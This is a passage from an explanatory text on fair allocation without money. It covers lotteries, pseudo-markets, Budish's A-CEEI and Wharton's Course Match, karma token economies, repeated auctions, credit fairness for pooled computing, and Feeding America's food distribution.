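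Random serial dictatorship can also create envy before the draw, although everyone has the same chance of choosing first. In *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) give an example with one morning, one afternoon and one night booking. Ana slightly prefers the morning to the afternoon, Ben slightly prefers the afternoon to the morning, and neither wants the night. Carla wants the morning or, failing that, the night. Ana gets the morning or afternoon in four of the six possible orders, while Ben gets the afternoon in five. Ana would therefore rather have Ben's lottery, because Carla competes with her for the morning but rarely affects what Ben gets. Connor and colleagues prove that a person can value someone else's lottery at up to √2 times their own, or about 41% more.

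Random serial dictatorship has the advantage that lying never helps, because the order is fixed and each person takes what they like best. Under probabilistic serial, a person can gain by lying in order to start on a contested item. Suppose Ana and Ben have their original values, but Carla ranks the afternoon first and the morning last. If Ana is honest, her expected utility is 0.65. If she claims to prefer the afternoon, she gets half of it before it runs out, then a quarter of the morning, and her expected utility rises to 0.70.

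People can gain by lying in the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism too. In an example from the Hylland–Zeckhauser paper, three people value three positions at (100, 90, 0), (100, 60, 0) and (100, 10, 0). The second person has an expected utility of 53.3 if she reports honestly. If she reports 77.46 instead of 60 for the second position, it becomes more expensive and the first position becomes cheaper. She mostly buys chances at the first, so her expected utility rises to 55.0. Opportunities like this shrink as the market grows.

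Aziz and Brown show that the gains from lying also disappear, even for groups that lie together, when each person has only two utility levels, one for better items and one for worse. This result depends on the requirement that everyone receive exactly one item, because without it even a single person can sometimes gain by lying.

| | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial | Hylland–Zeckhauser |
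|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Rankings, or a choice when one's turn comes | Rankings | Utilities |
| Efficiency | Ex post | Ordinal | Ex ante |
| Envy before the draw | Possible | None | None |
| Can lying pay? | Never | Sometimes | Sometimes |

*Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) describes the choice between the first two rules as a trade-off between honesty and both efficiency and envy-freeness. According to *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025), this trade-off shrinks when there are many copies of each item, because the two rules' outcomes converge. But more copies don't reduce the loss from ignoring how much people care. With a thousand copies of each booking and a thousand people like each of Ana, Ben and Carla, both rules would still give everyone the equal lottery.

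The case for using prices is strongest when many people agree on what is best but differ in how much they mind missing it. In a small group whose members know each other's tastes, random serial dictatorship is safer. Hylland and Zeckhauser also worried that people wouldn't bother to work out accurate numbers, and might rate everything below their top three the same. They expected the resulting loss to be small, since someone who doesn't bother probably doesn't care much about the difference.

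### Fairness before and after the draw

With equal budgets, everyone could buy anyone else's lottery, so, in Hylland and Zeckhauser's words, "No one will envy his neighbor before the lottery is conducted." After the lottery in the booking example, the two people who don't get the morning will envy the one who does. No rule could prevent this, because all three want the morning and there is only one morning booking.

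Economists often use a weaker test for indivisible goods, called *envy-freeness up to one good*, which allows envy that would vanish if one item were removed from the envied bundle. When everyone has one item, removing it leaves nothing to envy, so every assignment passes, even one in which the operator gives the morning to a friend. Fairness in assigning single items therefore has to come from the chances people had of getting each one.

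Whether that is enough depends partly on how much of the risk they chose. At the equilibrium prices, Carla could have bought a 70% chance of the afternoon, which would have reduced her chance of the night to 30%. She accepted a 37% chance of the night to get a better chance of the morning. In Dworkin's terms, the extra seven percentage points are option luck, while the other 30 are closer to brute luck because no lottery within her budget would have removed them.

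If the booking recurs every day, the operator can treat the lottery shares as shares of time. Over 60 days, Carla would get 38 mornings and 22 nights, and Ana would get 11 mornings, 30 afternoons and 19 nights. Nobody's result would then depend on a single draw. This doesn't work for things that can't be rotated, such as a kidney or a job.

People with equal budgets can end up with different chances of different items, and the market does not aim to equalize those chances. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe a market with 21 people and three positions, A, B and C, with seven places in each. Three people like C best, and they get it for certain because it is free. Ten people each buy a 70% chance of A, and eight each buy an 87.5% chance of B. One of the eight likes A best, valuing it at 100 and B at 86, but the higher chance of B is worth more to him than the lower chance of A. The three who like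 C do well only because their taste is unusual, and Hylland and Zeckhauser see nothing unfair in that.

### Constraints and other kinds of preferences

Operators often have rules about the overall result. A health ministry might have 100 doctors to place and want at least 20 of them in rural hospitals. In their work on constrained pseudo-markets, Echenique and colleagues turn this minimum into a maximum of 80 doctors in city hospitals. The maximum has its own price, which doctors pay in addition to the job's price when they buy a chance at a city job. Every doctor faces the same prices, so nobody envies anyone else's chances before the draw. The method assumes that doctors would rather have a rural job than none.

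If a limit applies only to some people, they may pay more than others for the same item, so the guarantee against envy holds only among people subject to the same constraints. The approach can also handle students choosing roommates. A student who buys a chance of living with Bob also commits Bob to living with her, and the prices reflect this.

Another extension drops the assumption that people judge a lottery by its average utility, which experiments have repeatedly contradicted. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, show that market-clearing prices still exist under much weaker assumptions. The no-envy argument is unchanged because it requires only that people choose the best lottery within their budget.

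In general, the market is efficient only in the weak sense that no other assignment would be better for *everyone*. In an example from Becker and colleagues, Ana and Ben both rank three items in the order a, b, c, while Carla prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c. In equilibrium, Carla has a half chance of b and a half chance of c. She would be just as happy with c for certain, and Ana and Ben would be better off with her share of b, so the equilibrium isn't fully efficient. For a broad class of preferences, Becker and colleagues restore full efficiency by assuming that people can put the items themselves in a consistent order, and by keeping the rule about the cheapest lottery.

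Their result also lets an operator who has only rankings use prices, by assuming that a person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better item. In simulations that Becker and colleagues cite, more than 90% of random cases with seven people had an assignment that everyone preferred, by that standard, to the one probabilistic serial produced. The priced version avoids such outcomes, but it still can't distinguish Carla from Ana in the booking example, because their rankings are the same.

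### When separate lotteries don't fit together

The final draw works because each person gets one item. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, show how it can fail when people get more than one. Two students will live in two dormitory rooms, A and B, for four years. The first student's lottery gives an equal chance of living in A every year or B every year. The second student's lottery gives an equal chance of starting in A or B, then switching rooms every year. No draw can carry out both lotteries, even though each room has one occupant on average in every year. If the first student stays in one room, the second has to stay in the other and can't alternate.

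Packages of computing resources can cause the same problem. Suppose there is one processor, one block of memory and one dataset, and two people each hold a lottery that gives a one-quarter chance of nothing and a one-quarter chance of each possible pair. On average, demand for each resource equals its supply. But any two pairs share a resource, so only one person can receive a pair, while the lotteries would require 1.5 pairs on average.

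*Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* solves this by having everyone choose a single lottery over complete plans, such as "the first student gets A every year and the second gets B." This makes the lottery a public good, like street lighting, which everyone shares even if they value it differently. Each person faces their own prices for the plans, and in a *Lindahl equilibrium* everyone chooses the same lottery at those prices. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova prove that some equilibrium lottery is efficient and envy-free.

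However, this is no longer an equal-budget market. In the proof, each person's income equals the cost of the chosen lottery at that person's prices, so incomes follow from the allocation. The absence of envy comes from a separate argument.

The guarantee of efficiency and envy-freeness is also weaker than it seems. Suppose the first student cares only about staying in one room, and the second only about alternating. The operator could toss a coin to assign the rooms and make both students stay put for four years. Both would have the same lottery, so neither would envy the other, and any change that helped the second student would hurt the first. The plan is therefore efficient and envy-free, although the second student has no chance of getting what she wants. Tossing another coin to decide between staying and alternating would also be efficient and envy-free, and it seems much fairer, so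 the operator needs another principle to choose between the two plans.

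## Allocating bundles of whole items

Students need several courses, nurses work several shifts, and an AI agent may need a processor, a block of memory and a dataset at the same time. If each participant receives a separate lottery over such bundles, it may be impossible to carry out all the lotteries without assigning more of some item than exists. An operator can sell whole items instead, but then a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes may not exist.

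If Ana and Ben have 1 token each and want the same reserved machine, no price makes it affordable to only one of them. But if Ana has 1.01 tokens, a price of 1.005 clears the market, because only she can afford it. The operator can toss a coin to decide who gets the extra hundredth of a token, so that both have the same chance. Babaioff and colleagues study when slightly unequal budgets are enough to make supply match demand exactly.

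With bundles, there may be no prices that match demand to supply, even when budgets are unequal. The economist Eric Budish gives an example in a 2008 draft of *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*. Four courses have two seats each. Each of four students most wants a different set of three courses, and would otherwise take only the fourth. Their budgets are 1,203, 1,202, 1,201 and 1,200 tokens. At prices of 402, 401, 400 and 399, each student has exactly enough for their three courses, so every course has three takers for two seats. If all the prices rise slightly, every student switches to a single course, which leaves one seat empty in each. Other small price changes make only some students switch, but none fills every course exactly.

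### Budish's theorem

The published version of Budish (2011) therefore allows both slightly unequal budgets and a small mismatch between supply and demand. This is called an *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, or A-CEEI. Everyone reports how they rank the bundles they could use, and the operator gives each person a random budget between 1 and 1 + β, for a small positive β. A solver then looks for prices at which people's favorite affordable bundles nearly add up to the supply, and each person gets their bundle.

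The *clearing error* measures the mismatch between the number of takers and the number of copies. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences for each item. Unsold copies of a free item don't count. In the example with four courses, the clearing error is 2 whether every course is one student over or one student short.

Let M be the number of different items, k the largest number of items anyone can receive, and σ the smaller of M and 2k. Budish proved that for any β above zero, some choice of prices and of budgets between 1 and 1 + β gives everyone their favorite affordable bundle with a clearing error of at most √(σM)/2. The operator can choose the budgets in advance, at random or by seniority, and the solver needs to adjust them only by arbitrarily small amounts.

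At Harvard Business School, students chose five courses a semester from about 50, so σ is 10 and the clearing error is at most √500/2, or about 11. Within that limit, one course could be off by 11 seats, or 13 courses by 3 seats each, out of about 4,500 seats in total. The clearing error is a Euclidean distance, so the number of wrong seats can be much larger than 11. If half the courses were off by two seats and the other half by one, 75 seats would be wrong and the error would still be within the limit.

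The limit on the error doesn't grow with the number of students or seats, so in a large market the error is a tiny fraction of the total. This depends on each person taking at most one copy of each item. If one person might want either every copy of everything or nothing, the theorem could allow a larger error than handing out nothing would cause. A-CEEI therefore suits reserved machines better than interchangeable hours of computing, which one agent might buy in bulk.

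Unequal budgets help because they stop people from switching all at once. If 500 students have 1,000 tokens each, and the price of the bundle they all want rises from 999 to 1,001, all 500 drop it. If their budgets are 1,000, 1,002, 1,004 and so on, only the first student drops it. One student's switch changes demand by at most one seat in each of 2k courses, and σ comes from this limit. Budish proves that there are prices near which some average of people's possible demands matches supply exactly. At most M switches are undecided at those prices, and the solver can settle them with an error of at most √(σM)/2.

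### Limits on envy and bad luck

Unequal budgets can cause envy, but A-CEEI limits this to envy *up to one good* (EF1), which would disappear if the envied bundle lost one item. Suppose Ana values a big diamond at 70, a small diamond at 25, a pretty rock at 3 and an ugly rock at 2. Ben values them at 52, 40, 5 and 3, and each person can take two. If Ana gets the big diamond and the ugly rock, and Ben gets the other two items, he envies her, but he wouldn't if she had only the ugly rock. If Ana could choose both her items first, she would take both diamonds, and Ben would envy her even if she lost one of them.

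A-CEEI guarantees EF1 if the largest budget is less than 1/(k − 1) above the smallest, which is 25% when people can take up to five items. To see why, suppose Ben has 1 token and would envy Ana's five-item bundle even after any one item was removed. Each of those five smaller bundles must cost more than 1 token, or Ben would have bought it. Every item appears in four of the five, so four times the cost of Ana's bundle must be more than 5 tokens. Ana would therefore need more than 1.25 tokens, which the budget limit rules out.

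Budish also proposes a guarantee that doesn't depend on what others receive. Ana's *maximin share* is the best she can ensure for herself if she divides all the items into as many bundles as there are people and then gets the one she likes least. In the example, she would put the small diamond with the pretty rock, so her share is worth 28. Ben would divide the items the same way, and his share is worth 45.

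With three or more people, it is sometimes impossible to give everyone their maximin share. For N people, A-CEEI instead guarantees each person at least what they could ensure by dividing the items into N+1 bundles and receiving the worst one. This guarantee is weak in very small groups. If two people share two diamonds, one of the three bundles must be empty, so each person is guaranteed nothing. The proof also requires budgets to be much closer to equal than the proof of EF1 does, with a gap of less than about 1/N.

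These guarantees rule out random serial dictatorship, which lets people choose whole bundles in random order. It gives the same result as a market with very unequal budgets. If students take up to five courses each, it is like giving each student six times the budget of the student who chooses next. When everyone needs only one item, even tiny differences in budgets are enough to produce this result, so A-CEEI gives the same results as random serial dictatorship.

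Several economists have proved that, under mild further conditions, only rules that let people choose their whole bundles one after another are both efficient and *strategy-proof*, meaning that lying never helps. A-CEEI relaxes both properties slightly. It is efficient only for the items it hands out, since a few items with positive prices may go unsold, and it removes the benefit of lying only in very large markets.

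### The points auction

Before A-CEEI, many universities, including Columbia, Michigan, Yale and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave students equal budgets of artificial currency. In a common version, students divide 1,000 points among the courses they want, and the seats in a 30-seat course go to the 30 highest bidders. Budish shows that this system can give students the wrong bundles, even though it looks like an equal-budget market.

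Suppose Alice values four courses at 700, 200, 50 and 50, and bids those amounts. The lowest winning bids are 900, 250, 100 and 75, so she loses every auction and is left with 1,000 worthless points. At those prices, she could have bought the first and third courses for exactly 1,000 points, and no bundle she could afford was worth more to her.

The auction mistakenly treats a bid as both a statement of value and an offer to pay. Let u(x) be the value of bundle x to Alice and p(x) its price. She should get the bundle with the highest u(x) among those that cost no more than 1,000 points. The auction gives her the bundle with the highest u(x) − p(x), as if she could spend the leftover points on something else. Some schools let students carry points over to the next semester, but leftover points are worthless after a student's last semester.

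Students therefore had to guess prices. Wharton's auction had several rounds, and after the first one students could sell seats as well as buy them. The school advised them to study past prices and to beware of the "mid-auction 'bubble'". If a course was going to be free, a student who wanted it did best to bid little and save the points, but a student who guessed wrong could lose the seat.

### How Course Match works

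In fall 2013, Wharton replaced the auction with Course Match, a version of A-CEEI for about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works.

Each student rates courses from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract up to 200 points for any pair. For example, a student who wants a course in entrepreneurship or venture capital, but not both, can subtract points for taking them together. Students also set a maximum number of credits. The software adds up the ratings, weighted by credits, to rank possible schedules, and shows students their top-ranked schedules so that they can correct mistakes. The software uses ratings only to compare one student's schedules with each other, so they are not bids.

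Each second-year student gets 5,000 tokens plus a different random amount of at most 80. First-year students have smaller budgets. Unspent tokens expire at the end of the semester, because saving them would give students a reason to misreport and another decision to make.

The software starts with random prices and works out every student's favorite affordable schedule. It then tries dozens of small price changes, such as raising the price of every overfull course in proportion to the excess. It adopts the change with the lowest clearing error, even if the error is higher than before, because reaching the best prices often requires passing through worse ones. If five steps in a row bring no improvement, it starts again from new random prices. In spring 2014, seven servers ran this search for 48 hours and solved 4.5 billion small optimization problems. An algorithm developed since then is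 much faster and has found prices with no clearing error on real course data.

The prices from the first search usually leave some courses with more students than the room can hold. Wharton can't run such a course, so Course Match raises the price of the most overfull one until half the excess students choose something else. It repeats this until every course fits. The higher prices leave empty seats in popular courses, which would otherwise go to whoever logged in first when changes opened before the semester. Course Match therefore gives students another 10% of their budgets to spend only on empty seats. Students take turns, with second-years first and, within each year, those with the smallest random extra in their budgets first.

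In the solution that Wharton first selected for spring 2014, the search left courses a total of 42 seats over or under capacity. Removing the excess left 86 empty seats in courses with a positive price, and the extra budgets reduced that to 13. Wharton then had to rerun the software in less time because of last-minute changes to the courses, but at token prices, the empty seats in the final allocation made up only 0.07% of the total value of all seats.

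Budish and colleagues considered removing students from overfull courses instead, either by lottery or starting with those who rated the course lowest. A lottery might have removed the students who wanted the course most. Using ratings would have rewarded students for exaggerating them, so the ratings would have worked like bids again.

The repairs don't undo the EF1 guarantee among students in the same year. With the extra 10%, one second-year can spend at most about 12% more than another's original budget. For schedules of up to eight courses, the largest anyone requested, the guarantee requires a gap of less than about 14%. The theorem about maximin shares doesn't cover Wharton's budgets. With 800 second-years, it requires a gap of less than about 0.13%, but the random extras alone create a gap of 1.6%. Students may still get their maximin shares, because many don't spend all their tokens.

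### Results at Wharton

Course Match spread the expensive courses more evenly than the auction, and students liked it better. The survey rows below show the percentage of students who answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone's schedule costs the same, and approaches 1 if one student has everything.

| | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the registration system effective | 24% | 53% |
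| Were satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Thought the allocation fair | 28% | 65% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, fall | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, spring | 54% | 32% |
| Gini coefficient for second-years' schedules, fall | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Gini coefficient for second-years' schedules, spring | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The survey compares different years, so other changes at the school could explain part of the improvement. The auction was also unusually unpopular at the end. In 2010 and 2011, 43% of students had found it effective, so the rise to 53% is smaller when measured from those years. The Gini coefficient can also mislead, because it counts a student as poor even if she wanted unpopular courses and got exactly those.

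Better evidence comes from an experiment that persuaded Wharton to switch. In Budish and Kessler (2016), *Can Agents “Report Their Types”?*, Wharton students reported their real preferences over real courses, then chose between pairs of schedules. A-CEEI did better than the auction on every measure of efficiency and fairness, but the differences were modest and a few were not statistically significant. The gains would have been larger if students had made fewer mistakes in reporting their preferences. Students also complained that A-CEEI was a "black box". Budish has a financial interest in the method because he holds shares in Cognomos, a company Wharton later created from its software.

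### Random budgets with one set of prices

A-CEEI draws the budgets first and then finds prices for them. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025) reverses the order with *competitive equilibrium from random incomes* (CERI). Everyone has the same range of possible budgets, and the solver finds one set of prices at which demand equals supply on average. The operator then draws the budgets, and each person buys the best bundle they can afford.

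Suppose Ana and Ben want the same machine, and each person's budget is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.01. At a price of 1.005, each can afford the machine half the time, so average demand is exactly one machine. If the operator drew the budgets independently, both people could afford it a quarter of the time. The operator therefore draws them together, so that whenever Ana's budget is above 1.005, Ben's is below it.

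Keeping prices the same whichever budgets are drawn makes the outcome fair both before and after the draw. Before the draw, Ana and Ben have the same chance of getting each budget and face the same prices, so neither can prefer the other's lottery. After the draw, their budgets differ by at most 1%, so the same argument for EF1 applies as in A-CEEI.

A-CEEI lacks the guarantee before the draw and can waste chances. When everyone needs one item, it shares the flaw of random serial dictatorship. In the earlier example with one morning, one afternoon and two night bookings, all four people would gain by trading chances at their second choices. Under CERI, the morning and afternoon always cost the same, so nobody buys their second choice, and each person has a half chance of their favorite.

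CERI's disadvantage is that it can hand out slightly more copies of an item than exist. Nguyen and colleagues limit the excess for each item separately, regardless of the size of the market. Budish's limit applies to the whole market, so the entire error could fall on one course. With a separate limit, the operator knows how many seats to hold back in each course to avoid overfilling it. Wharton rejected holding seats back partly because it couldn't know how many it would need. However, some held-back seats may stay empty in popular courses.

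### Drafts and other rules without prices

In a *draft*, also called *round robin*, people take turns choosing one item at a time. A draft guarantees EF1 if the values of items add up, courses never clash and everyone is honest. Suppose Ana picks before Ben in every round. Ben likes each of his picks at least as much as the one Ana makes in the next round, so he wouldn't envy her if her first pick were removed. This argument can fail when two items are useful only together.

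Drafts also reward lying. At Harvard Business School, where the order reversed after each round, a student could gain by asking first for a popular course, even if she preferred an unpopular one that would still be available later. Budish simulated A-CEEI with the preferences of 456 Harvard students, and it gave them courses they ranked higher than those they got in the actual draft. But the draft would have done slightly better than A-CEEI if everyone had been honest, with an average rank of 4.09 in the fall, compared with 4.24. (The best possible average for five courses is 3.) The simulation's assumption that students would report honestly to A-CEEI is generous, because researchers have since found ways to gain by misreporting.

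The Technical University of Munich uses *bundled probabilistic serial*, a lottery without prices or budgets that Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra devised. It works like probabilistic serial, except that people gradually take shares of whole bundles. Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu (2018), in *Assigning Course Schedules*, report that the university used it to place 1,439 students in 67 tutorial groups for four classes in summer 2017, and 1,778 students the following winter. Students entered a few preferences about days, times and breaks, and the software ranked the possible timetables. A group could exceed its limit by at most three students, which matters little when groups have 30 or more seats. The main benefit over a simulated first-come, first-served system was less envy.

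The table compares these rules when people may want any combination of items. Most of it follows a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, who use only rankings to judge envy before the draw.

| | No envy before the draw | EF1 after the draw | Is honesty the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | No | Always |
| Harvard's draft | No | No | No |
| A-CEEI | No | Yes | In large markets |
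| Bundled probabilistic serial | Yes | No | In large markets |
| CERI | Yes | Yes | In large markets |

Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, argue that Course Match is a poor fit for a large public university because it is a commercial product with no public code and students are encouraged to read a 12-page manual. They also object that A-CEEI gives all students nearly equal priority, though an operator can change this, as Wharton does by giving second-years larger budgets.

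They used a survey of computer science students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to test four alternatives: the university's own version of serial dictatorship, round robin, an integer program and a method called Yankee Swap. The integer program maximizes students' total satisfaction but ignores how it is distributed. If every wanted course counts as one point, giving Ana five courses and Ben one scores the same as giving them three each.

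Yankee Swap avoids this by letting the student with the fewest courses go next. That student can take a free seat, or take a seat from a classmate who can replace it with another course that classmate wants. When people either want an item or don't, the method makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, keeps envy small and gives nobody a reason to lie. These guarantees require that an extra item never becomes more useful because of what a person already has. An agent that can use a processor only with memory violates that condition, whereas Budish's theorem allows any preferences over bundles.

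## Allocating repeatedly with a token currency

Suppose two priority slots come up every day and three people want them. If the operator handed out new tokens each morning and cancelled them each night, every agent would bid its whole budget every day, and chance would decide who missed out. If people can keep their tokens, spending a token on an ordinary day leaves one fewer for an urgent day.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between allocating once and allocating repeatedly with a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980. When an operator makes a single choice among three or more outcomes, without money and with no limits on what people may prefer, the only rule that is both strategy-proof and efficient is to pick a person at random and choose the outcome that person likes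 best. Asking how urgent each task is doesn't help, because everyone will claim the highest urgency. In a repeated market with a limited budget, a person who claims the highest urgency every day runs out of tokens.

### A karma market over four days

*Karma* is a token that people earn by giving way and spend to go first. In the version that Elokda and colleagues describe for priority lanes on a highway, each day has five steps:

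1. Everyone starts with the balance left from the day before.
2. Each agent submits a sealed bid, which can't exceed its person's balance.
3. The highest bidders get the slots.
4. Each winner pays the clearing price, which is the lowest winning bid.
5. The operator redistributes the day's payments to everyone.

Suppose a slot is worth 5 to someone with an urgent task and 1 to anyone else. Ana, Ben and Carla start with 12 tokens each, two slots are available each day, and the operator splits the payments equally.

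| Day | Who has an urgent task | Bids (Ana / Ben / Carla) | Winners | Price | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 6 / 3 / 2 | Ana, Ben | 3 | 11 / 11 / 14 |
| 2 | Ben, Carla | 1 / 6 / 9 | Ben, Carla | 6 | 15 / 9 / 12 |
| 3 | Everyone | 12 / 7 / 9 | Ana, Carla | 9 | 12 / 15 / 9 |
| 4 | Ben | 3 / 9 / 2 | Ana, Ben | 3 | 11 / 14 / 11 |

On day 3, someone with an urgent task has to lose. Ben loses because he won on both earlier days and has the fewest tokens left. His share of the payments then lets him easily outbid the others on day 4. Over the four days, the slots are worth 11 to Ana, 11 to Ben and 10 to Carla. Drawing two names at random each day would have given them 8, 10⅔ and 8 on average.

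An earlier paper, *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022), studies pairs of strangers who meet at random, such as two self-driving cars at an intersection. The winner can pay the loser directly, which needs no central account, or pay into a pot for everyone. The paper's simulations suggest that the pot can make the results fairer and more efficient. The paper also proves that an equilibrium exists in a large population, provided that the urgency of someone's needs doesn't depend on whether they won last time. The proof therefore doesn't cover a task that becomes more urgent each day it is delayed.

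According to the 2025 paper, the equilibrium in many such settings maximizes *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's long-run benefits. If all of Ana's values were ten times larger, the same allocation would still maximize the product. This suits a token market, which doesn't measure whether Ana wants things more than Ben does.

The operator also has to decide which resources should share a currency. If electricity and priority lanes share one, someone who never drives at rush hour can spend more on charging a car overnight. With separate currencies, that person would have no use for their road tokens.

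### Copying an auction for money

Auctions for money are much better understood than token auctions, so a designer might hope to copy one. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer found a general way to do this. The operator estimates how much each person would pay in total if the auction used money, gives them about that many tokens, and then runs a series of token auctions in which everyone pays their bid, whether they win or not. As the number of rounds grows, the outcome approaches that of the money auction.

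*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) explains that the method's budgets depend on how people's values are distributed, which the operator may not know. The method's guarantee also holds only in equilibrium, so it doesn't cover a person whose opponents depart from their equilibrium strategies.

The budgets may not be equal, either. If Ana would have spent $300 over the year and Ben $100, Ana starts with three times as many tokens. Copying the money auction requires this, but it also copies the advantage the auction gave Ana. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) uses a similar method for goods that several people can share, but gives each person a set number of tokens per round. Every round, it runs a money mechanism with tokens in place of money, and treats a person's reports as zero once their balance is too low to cover the largest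 possible payment.

### What a person can secure against any opponents

In another paper, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer worked out how much Ana can be sure of getting if the other agents bid carelessly or gang up on her. One item is for sale in each round, and the highest bidder pays their bid in tokens, which the operator then destroys. The paper compares what Ana gets with her *ideal utility*, the most she could get if she chose which rounds to win but could win only her fair share of them. With four equal people and 100 rounds, her ideal utility is roughly the value of her best 25 rounds.

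Ana can secure about half of this. Suppose everyone starts with 25 tokens, and her agent bids 2 whenever the item's value to her is in the top quarter of its usual range. The other three have 75 tokens between them, so they can outbid her in at most 37 rounds. They don't know which rounds matter to her, so on average those 37 include only about nine of her best 25. She can win the rest of her best rounds until her tokens run out, after 12 wins.

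If her agent always bids the same amount, opponents know exactly how much to bid to beat her. In *Online Resource Sharing*, Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) raise the guarantee to 59% by having her agent draw each bid at random between 0 and about 2.4. They also show that no bidding rule that ignores the remaining balance can guarantee more than 60% in this auction.

No mechanism can guarantee everyone much more, because the rounds people want most overlap. If four people each badly want a random quarter of the 100 rounds, nobody wants the item in about 32 rounds. Splitting the other 68 equally gives each person 17 of the 25 rounds they wanted, or 68%. With many people, the figure falls to 63%.

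*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this limit, with a guarantee of 62.5%, by removing the choice of how much to bid. Each agent either requests the item or doesn't, and the operator picks randomly among those that do. The winner pays 1.33 tokens if no other agent requested the item, 1.78 if one other did, and 2 if two others did. Ana's agent only has to request the item whenever its value to her is in her top quarter. If some people have much better agents than others, this simplicity may be worth more than the extra few percentage points, because it leaves little room for clever bidding.

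Computing jobs often need a machine for several rounds in a row. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos extended the guarantee of one half to this case in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023), using a first-price auction with a minimum price. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues report that one half is the best possible guarantee for such jobs.

The newest result uses a different benchmark, the *fair floor*. In a market of four equal people, Ana's fair floor is a quarter of the total value that four copies of her would get if each item went to the copy that valued it most. If her values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 0.2 per round. An equal lottery would give her 0.125, and her ideal utility is about 0.219. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, proves that Ana can secure the fair floor in the long run, even if everyone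 else colludes. To do so, her agent has to adjust its bids to the number of rounds left and her share of the remaining tokens. In the example where best rounds collide, this gives her the full 17 rounds out of 25. If everyone can secure their fair floor, no other allocation could make all of them more than 28.3% better off than they are in equilibrium.

But with evenly spread values, the shortfall that Csóka's proof allows is larger than the guarantee itself for about the first 3,000 rounds, or more than eight years of daily auctions. Ana will probably do better than this worst case, but an operator shouldn't promise the fair floor for a market that lasts one semester.

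These guarantees also assume that Ana's needs are independent from round to round and unrelated to other people's. If a conference deadline makes everyone want computing time in the same week, her opponents will outbid her in the rounds she cares about. The guarantees also don't automatically cover karma. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), which studies how to learn to bid in karma auctions, points out that most recent theory assumes a limited number of rounds and no new tokens. In a karma market with four people, if Ana's three opponents pay 2 tokens to block her, they get 1.5 back and she gets the other 0.5, so blocking her is cheap at first but slowly makes her richer.

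### Lending and reclaiming computing time

People who pool their own machines need a different way to account for past use. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each contribute one hour of computing a day. Ana and Ben want two hours every day, while Carla wants nothing for two days and then six hours on the third. A common rule, *max-min fairness*, divides each day's hours as equally as people's demands allow. Ana and Ben get 1.5 hours each on the first two days, and everyone gets one hour on the third. Over the three days, Ana and Ben get four hours each and Carla gets one, although each of them wanted six.

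*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) adapts this example from work by Vuppalapati and colleagues. In 2023, Vuppalapati and colleagues proposed a scheme that is also called Karma but has no bidding. It guarantees each person a fixed fraction of their own machines whenever they want them, and everything else goes to whoever has received the least so far.

Choosing the fraction is difficult. If it is 100%, Carla still gets only one hour on the third day. If it is zero, she gets all three hours and everyone ends up with three, but the scheme can then be unfair to someone who never borrowed. Suppose Ana and Ben share two machines. On the first day, Ana uses one hour and Ben wants nothing, so his machine stands idle. On the second day, both want two hours. Ben gets 1.5 and Ana gets 0.5 because he has received less so far. Ana ends up with 1.5 hours over the two days, but she would have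 had two if she had kept her machine to herself.

Credit fairness handles both cases by distinguishing lending an hour from leaving it idle. People earn credit only when someone else uses what they gave up, and they lose it when they borrow. Each person's fair share each day is their own contribution plus any credit or minus any debt. Carla starts the third day with two hours of credit and can claim all three hours. Ben earned nothing while his machine was idle, so he and Ana get one hour each.

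Zahedi and Freeman's mechanism, LendRecoup, is credit fair and never wastes an hour that somebody wants. In tests on data from a real computing system, it did about as well as existing mechanisms or better. An agent can't gain from a lie on the day it lies, but it might gain later. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no mechanism that treats everyone alike can be credit fair, efficient and fully strategy-proof at once.

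Credit fairness treats every hour that a person wants as equally valuable, so it doesn't distinguish an hour needed to meet a deadline from an hour for a background job. Bidding is meant to make that distinction. A research group with steady, similar workloads could reasonably choose LendRecoup and avoid bidding.

### Feeding America's Choice System

The best-known repeated token market distributes food. Feeding America, a US charity, receives truckloads of donated food and passes them on to regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017) describes the queue it used until 2005. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept a load, and lost its place even if it refused. The Idaho food bank was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. Feeding America handled only about a quarter of the food that food banks received and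 didn't know what they had from other sources.

Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the replacement with a committee that included eight food bank directors. One of them, John Arnold, told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Arnold later became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

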